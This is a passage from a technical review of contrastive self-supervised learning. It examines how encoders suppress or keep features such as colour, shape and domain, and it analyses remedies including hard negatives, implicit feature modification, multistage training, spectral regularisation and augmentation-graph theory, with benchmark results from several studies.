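These theorems explain suppression only if training tends towards solutions with small weights. Networks trained by gradient descent do tend towards solutions that are simple in some sense, which is known as simplicity bias, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether "simple" means small weights for this loss. In their simulations of the linear model, the class feature disappeared once an irrelevant feature had higher variance, which agrees with the theory.

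They also tested deeper networks on CIFAR-10 with two added random bits, a mild version of the test in which shared bits suppressed image content. Increasing the network's width setting from 4 to 64 and then to 128 raised class accuracy from 86.7% to 96.8% and then to 97.7%. On CIFAR-100, they added one bit and grouped the hundred classes into broader ones, and accuracy on the broader classes rose from 23.5% to 52.3% and then to 57.4%. However, the width setting enlarges the whole network as well as the embedding, and a larger network would probably do better even without added bits.

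Supervised contrastive training pulls together all inputs of a class, so it can remove the differences between subclasses, a failure called class collapse. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with labels for only the 20 broad classes, then tested how well a linear head could recover the original 100 classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall. In the linear model, too, the minimiser with the smallest weights loses the subclasses on new inputs, although some other minimisers preserve them.

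A weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses reduced both failures. On CIFAR-100 with one added bit the results were as follows:

| Loss | Accuracy on 20 broad classes | Accuracy on 100 subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Weighted sum | 63.9% | 35.7% |

Combining the two losses gives a modest gain here over using the better one alone. On MNIST with added bits, the combination reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for unsupervised training, but it was trained with the digit labels.

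### Temperature and hard negatives

Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature, which concentrates the repulsion on the negatives most similar to the anchor, and by using hard-negative sampling, which favours such negatives when assembling or weighting the batch. A parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours them.

The two methods have much in common. If each negative gets an extra weight of $e^{\beta s_k}$, its share of the push becomes

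$$r_k=\frac{e^{(\beta+1/\tau)s_k}}{\sum_j e^{(\beta+1/\tau)s_j}}.$$

At temperature 0.5, a $\beta$ of 2 therefore divides the push among the negatives exactly as a temperature of 0.25 would.

With an easy task (high temperature, small $\beta$), the Trifeature encoders represented colour well, and shape and texture poorly. With a hard task, this reversed. On STL-digits, making the task harder likewise improved the representation of the photographs and worsened that of the digits. At the easiest settings, a linear head classified the STL10 objects less accurately using features from the trained encoder than using features from an untrained one.

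An illustrative calculation shows why learning shape lowers the loss so little at a high temperature. A batch of 512 Trifeature images gives each anchor 1,022 negatives. About 102 of them share the anchor's colour, and only about one shares its colour, shape and texture. The calculation compares two encoders. One records only colour and places the ten colours as far apart as possible. The other records all three features and places different combinations at right angles.

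| Temperature | Probability given to the positive, colour only | Probability given to the positive, all three features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 48% |

The extra features matter a great deal at a temperature of 0.1 but hardly at all at 0.5, where a thousand dissimilar negatives still add up to a large sum. However, the calculation gives no reason to expect an encoder to record colour less well, since the one with the higher probability records colour too.

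In a later study, colour did not get worse. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, also trained SimCLR on Trifeature at several temperatures, and on images from CIFAR-10 with an MNIST digit added as a fourth channel. Accuracy with a linear head, in per cent, was:

| Feature | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |
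| Trifeature texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Trifeature colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 object | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |

Accuracy on shape was highest at the middle temperature, while accuracy on colour was perfect at every temperature. Guessing would achieve 10% on the CIFAR-10 objects, so even the lowest temperature recovered only a little. The trade-off between features evidently doesn't always hold. Robinson and colleagues describe the accuracy on colour as particularly noisy during training.

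### When all the negatives share a feature

Their Proposition 2 explains why a harder task can make an encoder lose a feature it had already learned. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share the same value of some feature within each comparison, though that value may differ between comparisons. Then every encoder that minimises the loss, again with unlimited negatives, suppresses that feature.

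If every cow and camel photograph in a batch was taken on grass, the push term is lowest when the embeddings cover the whole sphere evenly. The same is true if every photograph was taken on sand. At that minimum, photographs taken on grass and on sand have the same distribution of embeddings, so the ground cannot be inferred from an embedding.

Training at a low temperature comes close to this situation automatically. If an encoder sorts images mainly by colour, the negatives nearest the anchor share its colour, and the loss mainly pushes those away. Colour cannot distinguish them from the anchor, so the encoder has to use something else. The other negatives still contribute a little to the loss, so the encoder still has some reason to record colour, and how much of it survives may depend on the settings.

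Proposition 2 implies that one can remove a cue by comparing each anchor only with negatives that share it. If all the negatives for a cow on grass also show grass, encoding the grass does not lower the loss. This requires knowing the cue or being able to infer it, and the negatives must still differ from the anchor in the core feature. If they also share the anchor's class, encoding the class does not lower the loss either.

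### False negatives

A false negative is a negative that belongs to the anchor's own class. Unsupervised training cannot avoid false negatives because it has no class labels. With ten equally common classes, about one in ten random negatives is a false negative.

Concentrating on hard negatives gives more weight to false negatives, those from the anchor's own class, because inputs of the same class tend to be similar. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 negatives are false and have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor, while the other 900 have a similarity of zero. The false negatives receive 23% of the push at temperature 0.5 and 94% at temperature 0.1, so at the lower temperature most of the training signal separates the anchor from its own class.

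Spurious cues make this worse, which Trifeature cannot show because its features are independent. Among negatives that share the anchor's colour, still only one in ten shares its shape. A spurious cue, by definition, is correlated with the class. In the cow and camel example, 450 of the 500 photographs on grass show cows. If the encoder has recorded mainly the ground, the hardest negatives for a cow on grass are the other photographs on grass, and about nine in ten of those are cows, compared with half of random negatives.

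The encoder can tell those cows apart by pose, light or distance to the camera, but not by ground or species. The most useful negatives would be the 50 camels on grass, but selecting by similarity alone leaves them heavily outnumbered by cows. With class labels, one could pick out the camels directly. Without labels, hard-negative sampling is likely to work less well the stronger the link between cue and class, even though a strong link is the reason for wanting to remove the cue.

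Debiased contrastive learning corrects the push term for false negatives on average. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs belongs to the anchor's class, then the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over inputs of other classes is

$$E_{\text{other}}=\frac{E_{\text{all}}-\pi E_{\text{same}}}{1-\pi}.$$

The correction estimates $E_{\text{all}}$, the average over all inputs, from the batch. It has to estimate $E_{\text{same}}$ from views of the anchor rather than from other members of its class, and these views are usually more similar to the anchor than another cow would be. The correction also needs a value for $\pi$, and it does not identify which negatives are false.

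### Altering the embeddings instead

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which makes the comparison harder without choosing different negatives. It shifts the embeddings of the positive and the negatives in the directions that raise the loss most, then trains the encoder to reduce the loss on both the shifted and the original embeddings.

The best direction has a simple formula. Write $v$ for the anchor's embedding, $v^+$ for the positive's and $v_k^-$ for that of the $k$-th negative. Let $p_+$ and $p_k$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the positive and to the $k$-th negative. Differentiating the InfoNCE loss gives

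$$\nabla_{v^-_k}\ell=\frac{p_k}{\tau}\,v,\qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell=-\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}\,v .$$

Both gradients lie along the anchor. The loss rises fastest when the negatives move towards the anchor and the positive moves away from it. If no embedding may move further than a distance $\varepsilon$, the worst case is

$$v^-_k\leftarrow v^-_k+\varepsilon v,\qquad v^+\leftarrow v^+-\varepsilon v .$$

Since $v$ has length one, each negative's similarity rises by $\varepsilon$ and the positive's falls by $\varepsilon$. The altered loss is therefore

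$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau}} .$$

Training minimises the average of $\ell$ and $\ell_\varepsilon$. This takes two extra lines of code and practically no extra computation.

In the earlier example, a crop of a cow on grass had a positive with similarity 0.9 and negatives with similarities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss at temperature 0.5 was 0.80. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the positive's similarity falls to 0.8 and the negatives' similarities rise to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The altered loss is 1.04, and the average of the original and altered losses is 0.92.

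The hardest negative receives 67% of the push before and after the change. All negatives move by the same amount, so their relative shares stay the same. This is the main difference from a lower temperature. Rearranging the altered loss makes it clearer still:

$$\ell_\varepsilon=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_k e^{(s_k-s_+)/\tau}\Big).$$

The change is equivalent to multiplying the number of negatives by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 1.5 at temperature 0.5 and 55 at temperature 0.05.

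Robinson and colleagues describe the shift as removing the features that the encoder currently uses to tell the positive from the negatives. To illustrate this, they found the training image closest to each shifted embedding. For a car's positive, a small shift gave a different car in a similar pose and colour, and a large shift gave another type of vehicle in a different pose and colour. The algebra supports a more modest claim, that the shift proportionally weakens everything encoded in the anchor's embedding and cannot single out a spurious feature.

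On Trifeature, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the method improved accuracy on colour, shape and texture simultaneously at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, averaged over three runs. On STL-digits it improved accuracy on the STL10 objects only slightly, without reducing accuracy on the digits. The gains on ordinary image benchmarks were small. With momentum contrast as the base method, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. Training on the altered loss alone gave about the same average accuracy as the standard loss (76.0% against 75.9%), so the benefit seems to require training on both losses.

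The largest improvement was on lung scans of 9,180 people. An embedding trained with the method explained 61.5% of the variance in one measure of lung function, compared with 56.6% for the standard loss, and 69.1% in a second measure, compared with 66.1%. Accuracy in predicting the ratings of one form of emphysema and of breathlessness rose or fell by less than a point, depending on $\varepsilon$. None of these benchmarks separates a cue from a class, so they show somewhat better embeddings in general but don't show whether the embeddings rely less on spurious features. Robinson and colleagues also say that the method is not suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts.

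### Multistage training

Zhang and colleagues build on the same principle as Proposition 2, but keep the features that a harder task would discard. They first train an encoder in the usual way and group its embeddings into clusters. Then they train a second encoder whose negatives all come from the anchor's cluster. If the first encoder sorted images by colour, those negatives share the anchor's colour, and the second encoder has to use other features. Later stages use negatives that shared the anchor's cluster in every earlier stage. The final embedding concatenates the outputs of all the encoders.

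The clusters shrink quickly. Five clusters in each of three stages can produce 125 combinations, and each needs enough images to fill a batch.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SimCLR, with implicit feature modification and with feature dropout, a method that alters the input images to break the features an encoder already uses. Each method used its best temperature. Accuracy with a linear head, in per cent, was:

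| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Feature dropout | Multistage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature shape | 81 | 99 | 75 | 100 |
| Trifeature texture | 99 | 99 | 73 | 100 |
| Trifeature colour | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 object | 29 | 11 | 78 | 87 |
| MNIST digit | 98 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| CelebA hair | 84 | 82 | 81 | 85 |
| CelebA smiling | 75 | 70 | 89 | 79 |
| CelebA gender | 94 | 93 | 94 | 95 |

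Implicit feature modification worked very well on Trifeature shape but did worse than plain SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 objects. Feature dropout recovered accuracy on the objects but reduced it on the features that had been easy. Only the multistage method improved the suppressed features without losing accuracy on others.

It also used more resources, training three encoders for 200 passes each, while the two rival methods each trained one encoder for 200 passes. The extra encoders alone probably do not explain the result. In a longer run with two clusters per stage, the CIFAR-10 objects remained mostly suppressed up to stage 4, and then stage 5 suddenly learned them. That stage's own encoder also became less accurate on the digits, much as Proposition 2 would predict, but joining the stages preserved the digits.

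Zhang and colleagues resampled the CelebA images in the table so that hair colour, smiling and gender were independent. The images therefore do not test spurious correlation. If the cue and the class were correlated, a cluster based on the cue would contain mostly one class, and the later stages would be trained largely on false negatives. The final embedding would still include the first encoder's output, which limits the harm but does not help the later encoders learn the class.

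Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, the image-caption model, in three further stages. They tested it on MMVP, a set of image pairs that CLIP finds hard to tell apart, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger of two models and from 19.3% to 24.4% for the smaller. The larger model improved from 40.0% to 80.0% on colour and appearance but fell from 26.7% to 6.7% on orientation and direction. The category scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that each category has only 15 pairs and that the 20-point fall represents three of them.

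### Flattening the spectrum

Other fixes change the training objective without changing the negatives. Li and colleagues train on a contrastive task and a predictive task at the same time. An earlier version of their work combined contrastive learning with reconstruction, and Robinson and colleagues object that this protected some features by harming others.

Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, start from how the embeddings vary. The covariance matrix of the embeddings,

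$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\bar z)(z-\bar z)^{\top}\big],$$

where $z$ is an embedding and $\bar z$ the average embedding, has eigenvalues that give the variance along each of its main directions. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a single direction accounts for most of the differences between images. Ghanooni and colleagues identify early reliance on such dominant directions as a sign that the network is learning easy features, and they add a term to the loss that favours equal eigenvalues. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the cue. They report consistent gains in robustness and in transfer to other tasks for both SimCLR and SimSiam.

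The idea fits Xue and colleagues' linear model, in which features with a large variance take up the available dimensions first. The timing should matter, because rescaling the directions of a finished embedding would add no information, and a linear head with unconstrained weights could undo the rescaling. Any real benefit must come from what the encoder learns while training with the extra term. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) gives some indirect support, though its experiments did not involve spurious cues. Contrastive training in those experiments began with embeddings spread over many directions, but the spread did not stabilise until an explicit regulariser was added.

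Whether equalising the eigenvalues favours core features depends on where the spurious cue lies in the embedding. In *Spectral Disentanglement and Enhancement*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) report the reverse arrangement in models trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, where useful content occupies a small subspace while noise and spurious correlations occupy most of the remaining dimensions. Equalising the eigenvalues in such an embedding could amplify the cue.

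## From sketches to photographs: a case where it helps

The remedies described so far change how strongly an encoder records a dominant feature, but this change is not always necessary. An embedding can record an irrelevant feature clearly and still support a good classifier, as long as the classifier does not use the direction in which that feature varies. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found this in *Connect, Not Collapse*, where they trained classifiers on one kind of image, such as sketches, and tested them on another, such as photographs.

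They call the kind of image its domain. Here the domain serves as the cue, but unlike the grass behind a cow, it does not indicate the class, because clocks and butterflies occur both as sketches and as photographs. A classifier may still learn to separate clock sketches from butterfly sketches by something like the style of the pencil lines, and then fail on photographs.

### Accuracy in a new domain

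Shen and colleagues first pre-trained an encoder, without labels, on images from both domains. They then fitted a classifier on labelled images from one domain, the source, and tested it on the other, the target. This task is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

The usual approach is domain-adversarial training (DANN). It trains a second classifier to predict an image's domain (sketch or photograph) from its embedding, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail while still separating the classes of the labelled images. If this works, sketches and photographs have the same distribution of embeddings, which are then called domain-invariant.

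Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tests:

- **DomainNet**, in the version they used, has 40 classes in four domains: photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. This gives 12 ordered pairs of source and target.
- **Living-17** has 17 classes of animals from ImageNet. The domains contain different subgroups, so a classifier might learn "ape" from gorillas and face gibbons in the test.
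- **Entity-30** works the same way, with 30 broader classes such as "building".
- **STL-10 to CIFAR-10** moves between two collections of small photographs that share nine classes.

They also included SENTRY, which trains on its own predictions for the target images. They ran each rival both with its usual augmentations and with those used for contrastive pre-training. With the better of the two, accuracy on the target domain, in per cent, was:

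| Test | Ordinary supervised | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Contrastive pre-training clearly beat ordinary supervised training on all four benchmarks. It was competitive with the adaptation methods but can't fairly be called better, because the result depends on how those methods are run. Shen and colleagues tuned the adaptation methods on target test accuracy and trained them for nearly twice as many passes, both of which favour those methods. With training lengths matched, the best adaptation method reached 45.0% on DomainNet, 69.1% on Living-17 and 56.6% on Entity-30. But when they stopped each method at its highest accuracy on source test images, the best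 results rose to 46.3%, 79.2% and 63.5%, all above contrastive pre-training.

The DomainNet average also combines very different results for individual pairs. From sketches to photographs, pre-training reached 55.5% and DANN 48.2%. In the opposite direction, pre-training reached 43.8% and DANN 54.2%. Pre-training did better on all three pairs with photographs as the target, but on only two of the other nine.

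The first three tests used SwAV for pre-training. SwAV has no individual negatives, so the results are not direct evidence about the InfoNCE loss. A recent version of momentum contrast, which does use individual negatives, came within a point of SwAV on Living-17 (74.9%) and Entity-30 (63.0%), and reached 41.6% on DomainNet without tuning. SwAV's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on its lack of individual negatives. For STL-10 to CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues used an existing SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR images.

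### The augmentation graph and the spectral contrastive loss

To explain why this works, Shen and colleagues build on HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. The central idea is the augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce, and the weight of the edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of drawing them as a positive pair:

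$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

where $\bar x$ is a random original image and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$. Two photographs in a training set almost never share a view. The graph covers every image that could occur, however, so a chain of intermediate images can connect two very different French bulldogs.

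HaoChen and colleagues then replace the InfoNCE loss with the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x)^{\top}f(x^{-})\big)^2\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair, and $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn image. The first term pulls positive pairs together, as before. The second term pushes independent views apart, but it averages their squared similarities, whereas InfoNCE takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The substitution is reasonable, since embeddings trained this way matched or beat several strong methods in the experiments of HaoChen and colleagues.

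The advantage is that the minimum has a simple description. Write $w_x$ for the total weight of the edges at $x$. Up to a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_{x,x'}\Big(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}\;f(x)^{\top}f(x')\Big)^2 .$$

The ideal similarity of two views is therefore $w_{xx'}/(w_xw_{x'})$, which is how often they occur as a positive pair divided by how often they would if drawn independently. An embedding with few dimensions can only approximate these similarities. The best approximation keeps the eigenvectors of the graph's normalised weight matrix that have the largest eigenvalues, which represent the strongest patterns in the graph, and discards the rest.

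HaoChen and colleagues prove that some linear head on these embeddings has a small error if few views could belong to two classes and the embedding has enough dimensions for all the clusters in the graph. The theorem does not cover a head fitted only on sketches, because it could separate the sketches in a direction that is wrong for photographs.

### Four images

Shen and colleagues work out an example with four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Augmentation can make them hard to tell apart, because the crops keep as little as 8% of an image, which may leave only a curved edge, and colour distortion sometimes removes the colour altogether.

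Take one view of a positive pair and ask which of the four images it resembles, then ask the same of the other view. Four links describe how likely each combination is:

- $r$, that the two views resemble images with the same class and domain
- $c$, the class link, that they share only the class
- $s$, the cue link, that they share only the domain
- $g$, that they share neither

The four links add up to 1. They follow from what augmentation does to a single image. Let $r'$, $c'$, $s'$ and $g'$ be the probabilities that it changes nothing, only the domain, only the class, or both. Two views can end up sharing only the class in two ways. Either one view stays unchanged and the other changes domain, or one changes class and the other changes both. This gives $c=2(r'c'+s'g')$. Working out $g$ in the same way gives

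$$c-g=2(r'-s')(c'-g').$$

So $c$ exceeds $g$ if augmentation is more likely to change nothing than to change the class, and more likely to change only the domain than to change both.

An embedding of four images can use four coordinates. One is the same for all images, one separates the domains and one separates the classes. The last is the product of the domain and class signs. For each coordinate, its strength $\lambda$ is the average product of its signs in the two views of a positive pair. The class sign agrees with probability $r+c$ and disagrees with probability $s+g$, so its strength is $r+c-s-g$. With $r=0.50$, $s=0.25$, $c=0.15$ and $g=0.10$, the strengths are:

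| Coordinate | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $r+s-c-g=0.50$ |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $r+c-s-g=0.30$ |
| Product | + | − | − | + | $r+g-c-s=0.20$ |

If a coordinate takes the values $+a$ and $-a$, it contributes $-2\lambda a^2$ to the first term of the spectral loss and $a^4$ to the second. (The cross terms between coordinates cancel, because the four images are equally common.) The sum is lowest at $a^2=\lambda$, where it equals $-\lambda^2$. Recording the domain lowers the loss by 0.25, the class by 0.09 and the product by 0.04. An encoder with three dimensions therefore drops the product, and its embeddings are, up to a rotation,

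$$\begin{aligned}
f(\text{clock sketch})&=(1,\;\;\;0.71,\;\;\;0.55)\\
f(\text{butterfly sketch})&=(1,\;\;\;0.71,\,-0.55)\\
f(\text{clock photo})&=(1,\,-0.71,\;\;\;0.55)\\
f(\text{butterfly photo})&=(1,\,-0.71,\,-0.55).
\end{aligned}$$

We then fit a linear head on the two sketches. They differ only in the third coordinate, so the head with the smallest weights puts all its weight there. The photos have the same signs as the sketches in that coordinate, so the head classifies both photos correctly even though it was trained on no labelled photos.

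This happens even though the domain is the stronger feature. The clock sketch is at distance 1.10 from the butterfly sketch and 1.41 from the clock photo, so it is closer to the wrong class in its own domain than to its own class in the other. The result does depend on the head having small weights. The domain coordinate is the same for every sketch, so a head could give it any weight and offset it with the constant. Its predictions on sketches would not change, but its scores for all photos would shift in the same direction.

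The number of dimensions matters too. An encoder limited to the constant and one other coordinate would keep the domain and lose the class, much as in the linear model of Xue and colleagues. With all four dimensions, the head would use both the class and the product, which agree on sketches and disagree on photos. The clock photo would then get a score proportional to

$$0.30-0.20=2(c-g)=0.10,$$

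compared with 0.50 for the clock sketch. The answer is still right, but by a smaller margin.

The class link therefore has to exceed $g$, but it need not exceed the cue link. If we swap $c$ and $g$, so that $c=0.10$ and $g=0.15$, the class's strength falls to 0.20 and the product's rises to 0.30. A three-dimensional encoder now keeps the product and drops the class. The head still separates the two sketches perfectly, but it labels the clock photo a butterfly and the butterfly photo a clock.

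### From four images to many

Shen and colleagues extend the argument to any number of classes, with many images in each, by drawing the graph's edges at random with probabilities set by the four links. If $r$ is the largest link and both $c$ and $s$ exceed $g$, then with high probability a linear head fitted on the source domain has a small error on the target. The bound on this error shrinks as the number of images grows and as $c$ and $s$ rise further above $g$. They also prove that another linear head can predict the domain with a small error.

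In a further example, contrastive pre-training can beat domain-adversarial training (DANN). There are two labelled source images and six target images, and augmentation cannot reach two of the target images from any labelled image. Neither ordinary supervised training nor DANN determines the class of those two, so some optimal solutions of each method get both wrong, giving a target error of one third. Contrastive pre-training gets all six right if $c>s+g$, because the unreachable images have strong links to other target images of their own class.

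In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) object that the random-graph model relies on a strong symmetry that probably does not hold in practice. Their theorem requires every target image to have a much stronger link to its own class in the source domain than to any other class there, but it needs neither the symmetry nor a condition on the cue link. A factor of eight is enough, provided the link to the image's own class is also not too weak compared with the overall links between clusters. The theorem applies to a modified linear head, built from the average embedding of each class.

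They also point out that class and domain can swap roles. With photos and sketches of dogs and cats, a head trained to tell dogs from cats on photos works on sketches, and a head trained to tell photos from sketches on dogs works on cats. Shen and colleagues observed both results. A theory that required the class link to exceed the cue link could explain only one of these results. The encoder keeps both features, and the labels used to train the head determine which one is the class.

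Every class occurs in every domain here, and the four-image calculation also gives all combinations of class and domain equal weight. A spurious correlation makes some combinations rare, so the result may not carry over to datasets with one. Waterbirds is an example, and researchers have measured the same links there.

### Testing the explanation on real images

Nobody can compute the links of a real dataset exactly. Shen and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell apart augmented images from two combinations of class and domain, such as clock sketches and clock photos. The more errors it makes, the stronger the link. They did this once with networks trained from scratch and once by adapting CLIP, the image-caption model. Average errors, in per cent, were:

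| Dataset and classifier | Cue link | Class link | Sharing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, from scratch | 32.9 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| DomainNet, CLIP | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Living-17, from scratch | 21.4 | 36.6 | 19.6 |

In every row, both links exceed the link between images that share neither class nor domain, as the theory requires. The sizes of these links are much less certain. On DomainNet, the class link is 1.1 times the value in the last column by one method and 8.5 times by the other, so we cannot tell from these measurements whether a condition such as the factor of eight holds. Shen and colleagues treat the measurements only as relative estimates.

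They next asked whether the links predict accuracy. For the 12 DomainNet pairs they fitted

$$\text{target accuracy}\approx\Big(\frac{c}{g}\Big)^{w_1}\Big(\frac{s}{g}\Big)^{w_2},$$

after adjusting for how hard each target domain was. The fit gave $w_1=14.9$ and $w_2=2.7$, with an R² of 0.78. It was about as good for one version of momentum contrast (0.79), weaker for another (0.60), and poor for DANN and SENTRY (0.21 on average). This contrast is encouraging, because a general measure of difficulty should have predicted the rivals' accuracy too. But the 12 pairs share only six sets of cross-domain links, since each set serves both directions. And an exponent of 14.9 means that a ratio only 1% higher predicts an accuracy about 16% higher, which is a lot to ask of rough estimates.

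An intervention by Shen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. On four Living-17 classes, they trained a classifier to recognise the domain, then pre-trained only on the images it classified most confidently, which do least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4–16% lower than with random subsets of the same size, and also lower than with the images the classifier was least sure of. The selection may have changed other things, such as the variety of the images. The experiment also used only the four classes whose domains were easiest to tell apart.

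The theory does not fully explain the results of pre-training on one domain at a time. On Living-17, pre-training on source images alone gave 62.7%, no better than ordinary supervised training. Target images alone gave 70.4%, and both together gave 75.1%. On Entity-30 the figures were 52.3%, 60.3% and 62.0%. Adding source images to the target images helped, as one would expect if links between domains matter. But target images alone gave most of the gain over source-only pre-training, so pre-training on them evidently helps even without positive pairs that could connect the two domains.

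SwAV's embeddings were not domain-invariant. On DomainNet, a linear classifier using them could tell two domains apart with an error of about 8%, compared with 14% for DANN's embeddings. Telling two classes apart within a domain was about as easy, with an error of 7%.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether class and domain occupy different directions by comparing the weights of linear classifiers fitted for each. The average cosine similarity was below 0.02. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the usual size of a ResNet-50 embedding, typically have a similarity of about that magnitude. The similarity between class classifiers fitted separately on source and target is more informative. It was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far above chance.

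Shen and colleagues say that contrastive pre-training does poorly on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs. They suggest that weak links might be the reason, but did not measure them on that dataset.

### Forcing the embedding to ignore the domain

Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, take the opposite approach and use domain labels to make the embeddings more invariant. Their problem is also harder in one respect, because the test domain is missing from pre-training and the encoder cannot learn how that domain's images connect to the others.

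They train a small linear classifier to predict the domain from the current embeddings. From its output they compute $w_{ij}$, the probability that anchor $i$ and negative $j$ come from the same domain, and give each negative its own temperature:

$$\tau_{ij}=\max\Big(\tau_\alpha+\tau_\beta\Big(\frac{1}{N_D}-w_{ij}\Big),\ \tau_{\min}\Big).$$

Here $\tau_\alpha$ is the baseline temperature, $\tau_\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment, $N_D$ is the number of training domains, and $\tau_{\min}$ is a lower limit. When the domain classifier assigns equal probability to every domain, $w_{ij}=1/N_D$ and every negative has the baseline temperature $\tau_\alpha$.

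With two domains, $\tau_\alpha=0.175$ and $\tau_\beta=1$, a negative that probably shares the anchor's domain, with $w_{ij}=0.6$, has a temperature of 0.075, and one with $w_{ij}=0.4$ has a temperature of 0.275. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor, the first is pushed away about 470 times as strongly. The encoder then mostly has to separate images from the same domain, which is a soft version of the situation in Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues.

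Lewis and colleagues tested the method on handwritten 3s and 5s. The digits were reddish in one training domain, bluish in the other, and greenish in the test. They left colour distortion out of the augmentations, except in one run that shows what is possible when the experimenter knows the cue. With only 69 labelled digits for the linear head, accuracy in per cent was:

| Training method | Digit, unseen colour | Digit, training colours | Domain (red or blue) |
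|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive | 78.4 | 88.0 | 68.8 |
| Negatives from the same domain only | 72.8 | 89.6 | 49.6 |
| Penalty on differences between domains | 68.8 | 86.5 | 57.7 |
| Contrastive with DANN | 70.0 | 84.6 | 54.3 |
| Adaptive temperature | 81.9 | 94.5 | 52.0 |
| Standard with colour distortion | 97.8 | 97.6 | 49.0 |

The adaptive temperature improved accuracy on the unseen colour by 3.5 points and made the domain almost unreadable (guessing gives 50%). The other three methods that use domain labels also hid the domain, but did worse than standard training on the unseen colour, so hiding the domain evidently did not produce the gain by itself. Colour distortion, which alters the cue directly, did far better than any of these methods.

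The ranking also depends on the number of labels. With ten times as many labels, the penalty on differences between domains reached 90.8% on the unseen colour, slightly ahead of the adaptive temperature at 90.3%. Standard training fell from 78.4% to 71.6% on the unseen colour when the head had all 6,930 labels, although its accuracy on the training colours rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. More labels from red and blue digits presumably let the head rely more on features that work only for those colours.

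Lewis and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and the method needs colour to vary somewhat within each domain. When every digit in a domain had exactly the same colour, accuracy on green digits was close to guessing. In one variant, which refits the domain classifier on every batch, a linear classifier could no longer tell red digits from blue ones (50.2%). Accuracy was 97.4% on the training colours and 46.7% on green.

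## Birds on the wrong background: a case where two views of one image are not enough

Unlike in the clock and butterfly example, the four combinations of class and domain are not equally common in Waterbirds, so a classifier can fit most of the labels from the background alone. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on Waterbirds and four other datasets with a built-in cue. Worst-group accuracy was often low, even though they fitted the linear head on data in which the cue did not predict the class.

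Most of the experiments used SimSiam, which uses no negative pairs, and the main ones were repeated with SimCLR. All encoders started from random weights. The other datasets included CelebA, a version of Colored MNIST without the deliberately wrong labels, MetaShift and Spurious CIFAR-10. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious cue is an indoor or outdoor background. Spurious CIFAR-10 adds lines to each photograph in a colour that correlates with the class.

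### A head fitted on birds that match their background

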